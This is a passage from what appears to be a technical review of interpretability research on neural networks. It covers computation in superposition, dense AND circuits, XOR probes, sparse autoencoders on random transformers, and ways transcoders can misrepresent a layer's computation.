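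Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the loss in 400 small networks that varied in width, number of features and sparsity. They measured how much interference remains under the best linear read-off of each trained code. It was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum after training with squared error, but 1.0002 times the minimum after training with the fourth power of the error. Random codes also come within 0.05% of the minimum, so the low figure doesn't show that training found an unusually good code. Trained codes did score higher than untrained ones on a different measure, roughly the number of features that can be active before some feature becomes undetectable. The advantage was 42% at the smallest width and 18% at the largest.

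### What this means for networks trained with other losses

Language models aren't trained with a fourth-power loss, but the exponent matters only because it penalizes many small errors less than one large one, and other properties of a network can have the same effect. Elhage and colleagues trained an absolute-value network with squared error, and its features still shared neurons. The network's final ReLU removed negative interference before the loss was computed, so the rank argument doesn't apply to it.

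Language models end in a softmax, which turns a score for each token into a probability by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. A token whose score is far below the top has almost no probability, so a small error in its score has almost no effect. But the loss is large if the model has ignored a token that does come next. Standard language model training therefore plausibly rewards sharing, at least in layers whose results go more or less directly to the output. It is harder to say whether this holds for earlier layers, because which of their errors matter depends on the later layers.

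*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) gives an example with a loss of this kind. The input to a one-layer ReLU network is a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens, and the network must assign equal probability to those tokens and zero to all others. The vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of the vector that the network passes along.

The trained network assigned each token a random-looking set of neurons, called its hash. The input weights encode which neurons belong to each hash, and the output weights have the same pattern. The layer activates all the neurons in the listed tokens' hashes to nearly the same level, even where several hashes overlap. A token gets the top score only if its entire hash is active.

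A Bloom filter, a standard data structure, works this way. It records a set by marking a few positions for each member. It never misses a member, but it can wrongly accept a non-member whose positions have all been marked for other members. Gibson's network had the same kind of false positive. On rare inputs, the listed tokens together covered every neuron in an unlisted token's hash, and the network spread the probability almost evenly over the listed tokens and the unlisted one. Tokens with all but one of their neurons covered received much less probability.

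These errors are almost always negligible but occasionally large, whereas the ε-linear definition requires a small error on every input. Gibson's account of the mechanism is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the trained network gets so close to equal probabilities. Gibson stresses that there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

### A dense circuit for universal AND

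Training doesn't always produce small codewords. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on U-AND, mostly with $m = 100$ inputs, $s = 3$ of them on, and $d = 1{,}000$ neurons. The 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, about five per neuron. A second set of trained weights reads the ANDs from the neurons.

With three inputs on, 3 pairs have both members on, 291 have one and 4,656 have neither. Newgas weighted the loss so that the three groups counted equally, which makes an error on a true AND count 1,552 times as much as the same error on a pair with neither member on. The weighting again means that small errors on the many inactive outputs add little to the loss.

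Most input weights are zero in the construction that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand, but none are zero in the trained networks. Each trained neuron's input weights take just two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of its inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent order. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table shows each class's activations with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on.

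| Inputs on | both weights 0.1 | weights 0.1 and −0.25 | weights −0.25 and 0.1 | both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| the first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| the second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 1 in the last row and 0 in the others, which is the AND. Hänni and colleagues use the same sign rule to read ANDs from a layer with random weights, so the trained network resembles a tuned random layer more than it resembles their sparse construction.

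Newgas offers an approximate argument for why training produces the dense circuit. In this circuit, other active inputs disturb each neuron more, but each reading averages over all $d$ neurons instead of the few that receive both inputs. The variance of the error is of order $s^2/d$, compared with about $s/\sqrt{d}$ for the sparse construction, ignoring logarithms, so the dense circuit has a smaller error when few inputs are on. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The network didn't separate its circuits even when it had 4,950 neurons, enough to give every AND its own.

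The result weakens the case for describing a layer by a few important connections, because every neuron contributes to every AND. It is weaker evidence that a layer learns to compute ANDs during training. When Newgas froze the input weights at random values and trained only the read-off, the same pattern of read-off weights appeared, and the two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. With ten or more inputs on, networks often failed to learn ANDs, particularly when their layers were narrow. Some networks output about 0.4 for each member of the pair that was on, which needs no nonlinear step, and in others the input weights stayed at their starting values.

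### Good performance with few neurons can have another cause

In the cases so far, researchers had to inspect the network's internals to find out whether it was sharing neurons. A 2026 experiment on recognising names shows why measuring the network's accuracy would not have been enough. The task was to distinguish the names of eight famous athletes, such as Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, from wrong combinations such as "Peyton Ruth".

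Two researchers first solved it by hand with six neurons. Each neuron responds to four of the athletes, and each athlete activates exactly three neurons. A neuron adds up the first names and surnames it responds to and subtracts 1, as in the AND construction. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons and passes the threshold of 2.5, while "Peyton Ruth" activates two and falls below it. The number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so 64 people would need 12 neurons.

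They then trained a network with six neurons on the same task. A couple of its neurons provided evidence for famous names in roughly this way. The others worked in pairs. Each pair gave every first name a score and the matching surname the opposite score, for instance +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, and +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. The scores for a correct name added up to 0, while those for "Peyton Ruth" added up to 1. The two neurons detected any total other than zero by computing its absolute value, using the same method as Elhage and colleagues' network.

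Two neurons can therefore recognise any number of names, provided that no first name or surname occurs twice. The layer computes a single function, the distance from zero, so its neurons aren't shared among functions in the relevant sense. The layer also doesn't record whose name it was, so later layers couldn't use the result to look up a sport. A network trained to recall facts about each person would need something closer to the first design. Networks with only two neurons didn't always learn this solution without help, such as a suitable starting point.

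The same caution applies to measurements of how much an MLP can memorise. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes hand-built MLPs that store $F$ facts with a number of weights proportional to $F\log F$, and reports that they come within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained MLPs. The number of weights is proportional to the number of neurons times the width of the vectors they read and write. For wide enough vectors, trained MLPs must therefore store more facts than they have neurons, so they can't use a separate neuron for each fact. But the capacity figures alone don't show whether the trained networks use codewords, dense circuits or some shortcut that suits the task.

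### Indirect evidence from language models

Nobody knows the correct list of functions for a language model, so the evidence is much less direct. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) write that even the evidence that models store features in superposition is indirect and comes mainly from the success of SAEs. For computation in superposition, they could cite only theory.

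Earlier evidence came from sparse probing, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues applied to language models in 2023. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property of the text from a layer's activations, and a sparse probe may use only a few neurons. In early layers, combinations of several neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated things, often identified a property better than any single neuron did. If the layer computed each property in a separate neuron, one neuron would have been enough. But the property may instead be an input to many neurons, in which case the probe provides no evidence about how many functions the layer computes.

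Activation plateaus bear more directly on the theory. Early in a transformer, researchers change the vector passed from layer to layer, then measure how much that vector changes near the end. Small changes have almost no effect, but beyond a certain size the effect rises quickly. A network that computes in superposition over many layers has to remove small interference, which would produce plateaus. Without such correction, one would expect the effect to grow roughly in proportion to the change. But training could make a network tolerant of small disturbances for many other reasons.

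### Are feature directions special?

Error correction for features should have a more specific signature. The network has to ignore interference, which mixes small amounts of many features, while still responding to a real feature. It should therefore be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to a change of the same size along a mixture of two features' directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

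They obtained candidate features from matched prompts. For example, the average difference in activations between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" gives a direction for gender. They made 33 such directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages. In the main experiments, they rotated the activation after an early layer toward a direction, without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which the effect near the end of the network passed a threshold.

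Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be these angles for two directions, and $\alpha$ the angle for a mixture with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. The researchers fitted an exponent $p$ to

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, mixtures are as effective as the pure directions, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. If $p > 2$, a mixture needs a stronger push. When the model is equally sensitive to two directions, the push needed for an even mixture is $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as for either direction alone, measured by $\sin\alpha$. The last column below shows how much this factor exceeds 1, calculated from the mean exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

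| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| from matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| from a search for directions with large effects | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | under 1% |
| directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1% |
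| random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |

If the hypothesis were false, the top three rows should look like the bottom three. The strictest control uses differences between random activations, computed in the same way as the directions from matched prompts but without a shared concept. The result for matched prompts held in all six models and for other layers, thresholds and measures of the effect. When the researchers gradually rotated the matched-prompt directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

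The effects are small, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their measurements understate the true exponents because their directions only approximate the model's own features. They support this with a small network that removes noise from its inputs and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. Its true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions that were moderately off gave 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the exponents in the language models. The small network has two layers, yes/no features and an unusual activation function, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

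They offer other explanations of the result. Typical activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the network may push disturbed activations back towards that surface without representing features as fixed directions. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the largest exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so an exponent above 2 doesn't prove that a direction is a feature.

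Even if language models do correct errors feature by feature, their layers don't necessarily compute more functions than they have neurons. A layer that gives each function its own neuron but receives its inputs in superposition also has to keep interference from affecting its outputs, and a threshold in each neuron could produce the same preference for pure directions. The argument for $p > 2$ depends partly on the number of directions, because a response with $p = 2$ can single out at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions. But 33 directions are far fewer than that limit.

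A direct test would count the nonlinear functions that a trained MLP layer computes and compare that count with the number of neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues came closest to this when they decomposed a four-layer language model. They found fewer pieces than neurons, but one piece can serve several functions, so the number of functions could still be higher or lower than the number of neurons.

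## Is a function that can be read off one that the network computes?

The number of nonlinear functions a layer computes depends on what we count as computing one. If we count every function that some read-off vector recovers accurately, then even a layer with random weights computes every pairwise AND of its inputs, although nothing uses its output. The same problem arises in language models, where researchers often look for a function by training a linear probe, which is a read-off vector fitted to examples.

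### XORs that nobody expected

Marks (2024) encountered this problem in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post that began as an attempt to refute another researcher's claim. The claim was that when a language model linearly represents two properties, it also linearly represents their XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two holds. XOR is a good test because a linear probe can't compute it from the two properties alone. At best, the probe can compute a function like OR, which matches XOR in three of the four cases, so its accuracy is at most 75% when the cases are equally common.

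Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about where cities are and their negations, then applied probes to Llama-2-13B's activations at the final full stop, after layer 14. The three features were whether the statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. Probes for the XORs of these features were perfect or nearly perfect in every case Marks tried, including "Alice" XOR "not", which has no obvious use. XOR probes also worked for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

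In another experiment, Marks took the activations for the negated statements and subtracted their average from each one, then did the same for the statements without "not". A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect "Alice" XOR "not", so the XOR had a direction of its own. That direction was faint, though. The XOR was visible only from about the sixth direction of greatest variation onwards, while "not" and "Alice" showed up in the first and third.

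The evidence for arbitrary XORs is weaker than these accuracies suggest. Each probe had 5,120 weights but only 2,400 training examples, and readers noticed that some accuracies in a control experiment were well below 50%, which shouldn't happen with independent test data. Marks traced this to how the data were split. If true statements about India are overrepresented in the training part of a small balanced dataset, they are underrepresented in the test part. This lowers scores, so it can't explain near-perfect ones, and Marks reran the experiment with 10,000 inputs as a check. However, one reader who used 100,000 Amazon reviews and a different model reported over 90% accuracy for each property but at most 75% for the XOR, and had low confidence in the result. Others found that the small model Pythia-70M beat 75% only at its last layer and at one point in its training.

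The faintness of the XORs also helps explain a puzzle that Marks raised, which is why probes usually keep working when the text changes. Suppose we train a probe for property $a$ only on text where some other property $b$ is off. On that text, $a$ and $a$ XOR $b$ always agree, so the probe uses both. Let the XOR direction be $\rho$ times as strong as the direction for $a$. The probe's reading then has size $1+\rho^2$ on the training text, but $1-\rho^2$ on text where $b$ is on, because $a$ XOR $b$ is then the opposite of $a$. With $\rho = 1$, the reading would shrink to zero and the probe would fall to chance. With $\rho = 1/3$, it only shrinks from 1.11 to 0.89.

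### Chance, by-product or purpose

Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result on random layers could explain these XORs. A layer that makes an AND readable also makes the matching XOR readable. If this explanation is right, a successful probe for an XOR is weak evidence about what the model does.

Marks had already tested a version of this idea by shuffling the weights within each of the model's matrices. "Alice" and "not" were still readable in the shuffled model, but their XOR could be read no more accurately than the 75% baseline. Taken at face value, this result is evidence against chance as the explanation.

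It doesn't rule out chance, because the shuffled model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem guarantees that a suitable read-off vector exists for someone who knows the weights, but Shi and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee doesn't extend to a probe learned from finite data. The theorem also requires sparse inputs. A reader of Marks's post passed lists of +1s and −1s through ten random MLP layers and could read off XORs only when the list repeated a shorter list many times.

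In the random layer that squares its inputs, the designed readout of one XOR has an error of about $q/\sqrt{d}$ against a signal of 1, where $q$ is the number of independent ±1 entries and $d$ is the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the error is about 0.1 for 10 independent entries and about 10 for 1,000. Copies of an entry don't increase $q$, so an XOR is easy to read from a long list with few distinct entries. The reader thought that transformer activations are often redundant, but perhaps not redundant enough.

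Training can also produce an XOR that nobody needs. Another reader suggested that a trained model represents $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present, because the two properties share attention heads or neurons. Suppose the direction for $a$ is $v$ when $b$ is off and $v+\delta$ when $b$ is on, and let $u$ be the direction for $b$. The activation then contains

$$a\,v + b\,u + ab\,\delta,$$

and the last term is an AND with its own direction. This would explain why the XOR disappeared when Marks shuffled the weights, since the interference comes from the way the trained model handles $a$ and $b$. Marks gave the most weight to a related explanation, in which the model has many useful features that each correlate a little with the AND, and the probe adds them up.

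A third possibility is that some XORs are useful. "Not" reverses the truth of a statement, so a model might benefit from computing XORs with "not" in general, even if it uses only some of them. The use of "true" XOR "banana" is less clear.

Marks worried that if models also represent XORs of XORs, they must represent exponentially many functions. This would not follow if accuracy fell as the number of features in the XOR grew, and there is reason to expect that it does. If we read the XOR of $n$ features as a weighted sum of ANDs and single features, each accurate to within ε, the error is at most $(3^n-1)/2$ times ε, which is 4ε for two features and 13ε for three. So a layer can make two-way XORs readable by accident without doing the same for XORs of many features.

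### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A person who trains a probe chooses the function to look for. An SAE learns its own latents, so one might expect it to find nothing interpretable in a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the vectors passed between layers. They compared each trained model with four variants:

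- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained vectors for tokens kept
- the model as it was before any training
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector.

Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension, with 32 latents active at once. For 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description of what activates the latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that activated it. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

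In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In smaller models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. The random networks were also closer to the trained network than to the control on standard measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens each latent responds to. This was measured by the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on a single token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth.

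| Network | Interpretability score, largest model | Entropy across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| trained | well above chance | rises with depth |
| random weights | similar to trained | mostly lower |
| control | near chance | high throughout |

The control has high entropy because its latents follow no consistent pattern, so entropy alone doesn't measure learned computation. High entropy is more informative when the latent also has a good description, but even the combination doesn't show that the model uses the latent.

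One reason for the result is that random layers pass on the structure of their input. If an input is a sum of feature directions, $x = \Phi b$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $(W\Phi)b$, a sum of new directions with the same coefficients, so a token that had a recognisable direction before the layer still has one afterwards. Heap and colleagues also found that the outputs of random two-layer MLPs can be easier to describe with few latents than the inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

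The token features that the SAEs find are therefore present in a random network, but the network doesn't compute them. The ANDs in a random layer are different because they are new functions of the input. The experiment doesn't show that SAEs find these chance ANDs. A chance AND probably accounts for little of the variation in the activations, so a latent for it would do little to reduce the SAE's error.

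Trained and random networks seem easier to tell apart in other settings, since earlier studies separated them in one-layer transformers and in models of chess. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare, whereas many concepts in language are. Shi and colleagues report a problem on trained networks too, where SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained SAEs on several common tests.

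### What a later neuron can read

Linear read-off can also miss functions that the network uses. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes how a layer stores features from how something else reads them, two properties that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation vector is a sum of their directions, each scaled by that feature's value. They are linearly accessible if weighted sums of the activations recover those values.

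In Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, a vector that makes $s$ active features linearly accessible on every allowed input needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as $s^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. An algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation of the vector needs only about $s\log(m/s)$ dimensions, where $m$ is the total number of features. A layer with a width between these two can store features that a search algorithm can recover but that no set of read-off vectors can recover on every input.

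A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum and then applies a threshold, so it can do more than a read-off vector, though far less than a search algorithm. For example, in the code with two features on one line, a test that requires a linear reading to be accurate within 0.1 would reject both features, even though the next layer can read them perfectly when at most one is active.

Thresholds may also affect how much a deep network can compute. The deep networks of Hänni and colleagues have roughly $d^{3/2}$ features and rely on approximate linear readings, while Adler and Shavit obtain nearly $d^2$ outputs by thresholding after each stage. Borobia and colleagues attribute this difference to what each stage passes to the next. Shi and colleagues argue that exact readings alone can't explain the gap between published widths, because any linear reading of a yes/no value with an error below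 1/2 becomes exact after a threshold. The constructions also solve different tasks.

### Four tests for "computed"

Researchers could mean at least four things when they say that a layer computes a function:

- *Readable:* some read-off vector gives the function's value to within ε.
- *Read by later weights:* the weights after the layer contain something close to that read-off vector.
- *Effective:* changing the function's value in the activations changes the output in the way the function would predict.
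- *Selected:* training produced the function because it lowered the loss.

We can compare two ANDs. The first is in a random layer with 10,000 neurons and 1,000 input features, three of which are on, and another random layer follows it. The second is the AND of inputs 3 and 11 in the 16-neuron network that Adler and colleagues trained to output "true" when both inputs in any of eight pairs are on.

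| Test | AND in the random layer | AND in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| readable | yes, with a typical error of 0.07 | at least roughly, from six shared neurons |
| read by later weights | no more than any other direction | yes, but only in a total over all eight pairs |
| effective | no more than a random change of the same size | it should be, with side effects on other pairs |
| selected | no | yes |

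The random layer gets a nonzero score on the second test because two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01, so every neuron in the next layer reads every AND a little. To pass, an overlap has to be well above that level. In the trained network, the output weights do read the six neurons, but they add up the evidence for all the pairs without separating them. We could say that the network uses eight ANDs, or that it uses a single function that is true when any pair is on.

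Testing whether an AND is effective is difficult because changing one AND also changes others. The random layer has 499,500 read-off vectors in a space of 10,000 dimensions. If we shift the activations along one of these vectors just far enough to change its reading by 1, each of the other readings moves by about 0.01, but the squares of those movements add up to about 50. If the output changes, we can't tell whether the chosen AND or the combined small changes caused it. A fair test has to compare the result with that of random changes of the same size. The trained network has a milder form of the problem. Switching off the codeword for inputs 3 and 11 also switches off two of the four neurons used for inputs 9 and 13.

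Comparing with chance is a good first step in showing selection. If half of the 16 neurons have positive output weights and the signs of the input weights are random, two inputs should share about two positive neurons. Inputs 3 and 4, which are not a pair, share two, while inputs 3 and 11 share six. But a comparison with a random network isn't enough, because a function can appear only after training and still be a by-product, as with Marks's XORs. Showing selection also requires evidence that the function lowers the loss.

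A network can also learn to use a function that it has by chance. In Newgas's networks, the input weights were random and frozen, but training selected how the function was read off. So the tests on later weights and on effects matter more than the function's origin for describing what a network does, though selection helps explain why the network does it.

### What the three views need

The view that a network is a compressed copy of a larger one needs a criterion for which readable functions count as computed. If all of them counted, the larger network would need a neuron for every AND that can be read off a random layer, and more neurons for three-way ANDs and XORs. Its size would depend on how much error we accept rather than on what the network had learned. Olah and colleagues define a real weight as one whose removal raises the loss. This definition avoids the problem and also requires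 the function to have an effect.

The second premise of the argument that a layer has no sparse description is based on which functions can be read off the layer's activations. A random layer's activations give no basis for picking out a short list of ANDs, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because later weights may use only a few of those functions, or only a few may be active at a time. A long list of successful probes isn't enough to support the conclusion. Researchers would have to show that many functions affect the output on typical inputs, and that no other choice of features makes that number small.

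The weights-based view judges pieces of the weights by their effects. A piece counts if removing it changes the output, whether or not anyone can read a function from the activations. This avoids the problem with random read-off but can miss ANDs, as in the U-AND layer, where each piece belongs to a single feature. One could detect an AND by removing the pieces for its two features separately and then together, and checking whether the combined effect on the output differs from the sum of the separate effects. A difference would show only that the two features interact somewhere in the network, so the researcher would still have to rule out interactions in other layers.

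## Can a sparse dictionary reproduce the computation, and at what size?

We know which pairwise ANDs the U-AND layer makes readable, so we can calculate the size of a dictionary that contains them all. The layer in the earlier example has 1,000 input features and 10,000 neurons. An SAE with one latent for each of the 499,500 pairs of features would need an encoder vector and a decoder vector per latent, each with 10,000 numbers. That comes to about 10 billion numbers, roughly 1,000 times the layer's 10 million weights.

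Despite its size, this dictionary would be accurate if the decoder vector for each pair had a 1 for every neuron that receives both features and a 0 for every other neuron. If $n \geq 1$ active features reach a neuron, its activation is $n-1$, while the decoder vectors of the true pairs sum to $n(n-1)/2$ at that neuron. These values agree when $n$ is 1 or 2 and differ by 1 when $n$ is 3. With three features on, about 72 neurons are active but only about one receives all three, so the squared error is under 2% of the squared length of the activation vector.

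### How the language changes the length

The same layer has much shorter descriptions in other languages.

| Description | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with one latent per pair | all encoder and decoder vectors | 10 billion numbers |
| its decoder vectors without the zeros | the neurons that each pair shares | 12.5 million entries |
| the layer's weights | one weight per feature and neuron | 10 million numbers |
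| list of pairs | two feature indices per AND | 1 million integers |
| rule | "AND every pair" | one sentence |

The list of pairs and the one-sentence rule leave out which neurons carry each AND. Even so, the order of the rows depends on the units used to measure size. The layer's weights are all 0 or 1, and only 5% of them are 1, so an ideal compression program could store them in about 2.9 million bits. The list of pairs takes about 10 million bits, at 10 bits per index. If the designer drew the weights with a random number generator, a few lines of code and a seed would reproduce the layer.

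A sparse dictionary can't state a rule like "every pair", so it has to list each pair separately. A layer that needs 10 billion numbers in this format may therefore still be doing a simple computation. But some computations have no short description. If a network computes a million arbitrary ANDs out of the 50 million possible with 10,000 features, specifying the pairs takes about 7 million bits in any language, by Adler and Shavit's counting argument.

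The number of latents isn't the obstacle in this example, because following the advice to use about $d^2$ latents would give 100 million, about 200 times the number of pairs.

### When many inputs are active

A list of ANDs can also stop being sparse. With $s$ features on, $s(s-1)/2$ ANDs are true at once, which is 3 for three features and 4,950 for a hundred. Hänni and colleagues note that the number of active outputs grows as $s^2$, so one of their bounds on the output error is about $s/\sqrt{d}$ instead of $\sqrt{s/d}$, or ten times as large when a hundred features are active.

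The example layer couldn't handle a hundred active features. About five of them would reach each neuron, and a pair with one feature on would give a reading of about 5 instead of 0. Bringing this reading back to 0.10, its level when only three features are on, would require reducing the connection probability $p$ to about 0.001. Giving each pair 25 shared neurons would then take about 25 million neurons, which saves neurons only if there are more than about 7,000 input features. The 4,950 true ANDs would be a tiny fraction of the total in such a layer, but a person following the layer on one input would still have to read 4,950 rules.

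Language models may have this many active features. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues each averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token. If a layer computed the AND of every pair of 300 active features, 44,850 ANDs would be true.

But later layers may use only some of the ANDs. If they use a million of the 50 million pairs from 10,000 features, and the choice of pairs is unrelated to which features occur together, a hundred active features make only about 99 of the used ANDs true. A list of the used ANDs is then about as sparse as the input. In practice, useful ANDs probably combine features that often occur together, so more of them would be true at once. An SAE fitted to the neurons' activations can't identify the used ANDs, and a transcoder has only the layer's output as a guide.

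### Right outputs by different steps

Olah argues that transcoders can describe the wrong mechanism even when their latents are readable and their error is low, because they model the computation itself. His example is a transcoder that memorised one repeated input. SAEs don't carry this risk because they model what the activations contain, so a poor choice of latents makes the computation hard to follow but doesn't misrepresent it.

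In that experiment the layer computes absolute values, and the repeated input is the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$. In the other inputs, each coordinate is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. Olah penalised the latents with a function close to a count of how many are active, because the usual penalty on total activation produced duplicate latents. The memorising latent has the form

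$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the repeated input gives $p \cdot x = 3$, so the latent has activation 1 and correctly outputs $p$. On an input with only one or two of the three coordinates active, its activation is zero.

If the first coordinate of $p$ changes from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs $(0.9, 1, 1)$ in the first three coordinates, but the memorising latent has activation 0.9 and outputs $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. The transcoder therefore misrepresents what each output depends on, even though its output at $p$ is correct.

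Olah varied the number of times the input was repeated and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that memorisation depended on their product. A strong penalty can therefore cause memorisation even when repetition is modest. A latent for a repeated input isn't always a mistake, since language models themselves memorise some passages.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a two-layer example, which its forum version describes in detail. A hand-built network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$. Four neurons in the first layer, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, detect the XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer latents. Four of its first-layer latents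 each recognised one combination of inputs that makes the formula true and wrote the final answer directly. But the network does use the intermediate step, since cutting the connection between its two layers destroys the answer.

The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it rises only a little when an already active latent writes to more layers. A latent that writes equally strongly to four layers has a combined decoder vector only twice as long as if it wrote to one, while four separate latents would incur four times the penalty of a single latent.

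Comparing the network and the transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1, as a commenter on the forum version suggested, might not expose the shortcut. An idealised transcoder could have four latents such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, one for each combination that makes the formula true. Their sum equals the network's answer for all inputs between −1 and 1, so researchers would have to use inputs outside that range or intervene on the intermediate step to tell the two apart.

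Language models show signs of the same behaviour. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the traced contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but they came about evenly from all layers when each layer had its own transcoder. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

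### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

Olah's proposed remedy uses the layer's Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give how fast each output changes with each input. At the repeated input, the parts of the two Jacobians that concern the first three coordinates are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

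Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between these matrices, which is 6 here, to the training loss. Whole Jacobians would take a lot of compute for a large model, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and penalises $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\rVert^2$. This penalty takes little compute and is, on average, proportional to the full squared difference. In the toy model, it removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly off.

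A transcoder could keep a penalty on total activation low by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases. Such a latent can change the Jacobian substantially while its activation is almost zero. Olah's alternative penalty reduces this problem.

Superposition causes a more basic difficulty. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large term for that feature and nine small terms for the others. He regards the small terms as by-products that a transcoder shouldn't have to match.

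The U-AND layer shows how large this effect can be. With three features on, each of the roughly 72 active neurons responds to small changes in any of the roughly 50 features it receives, while the dictionary of ANDs responds only to changes in the three active features. If we count neurons and latents exactly at their thresholds as off, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is only about 0.2, even though the dictionary reproduces the activations to within 2%. For yes/no features, a fairer test would be to switch a feature fully on or off and compare the changes in output. The dictionary of ANDs does well on this test while few features are on.

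Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the same kind of similarity for six transcoders on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons. Latents that closely resemble single neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' score, and the other latents explained only around 0.1, except in the last few layers. The other latents' low score is a poor result if they are meant to describe how the layer responds to small changes. It is harder to interpret if they represent features spread over many neurons, because the example above shows that correct latents of that kind can score low.

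### What dictionaries leave out of language models

Transcoders for language models don't reproduce the MLP layers exactly, and the size of the error depends on how it is measured. Researchers at Anthropic use attribution graphs to trace how a model reaches an answer. The graphs show how strongly active latents influence each other and the output, and they include error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Because these nodes make up the difference, the graph matches the model exactly on a given prompt when the attention patterns are held fixed, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

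The table combines the SAE result of Templeton and colleagues with later figures that Shi and colleagues collected from Anthropic's reports.

| Model and method | Measure | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs (2024) | variance of the activations | up to 35% |
| 18-layer model, one transcoder per layer (2025) | influence on paths from input to output that pass through an error node | 63% |
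| 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder (2025) | the same | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, attribution graphs (2025) | prompts without a satisfying explanation, in the researchers' own judgement | about 75% |

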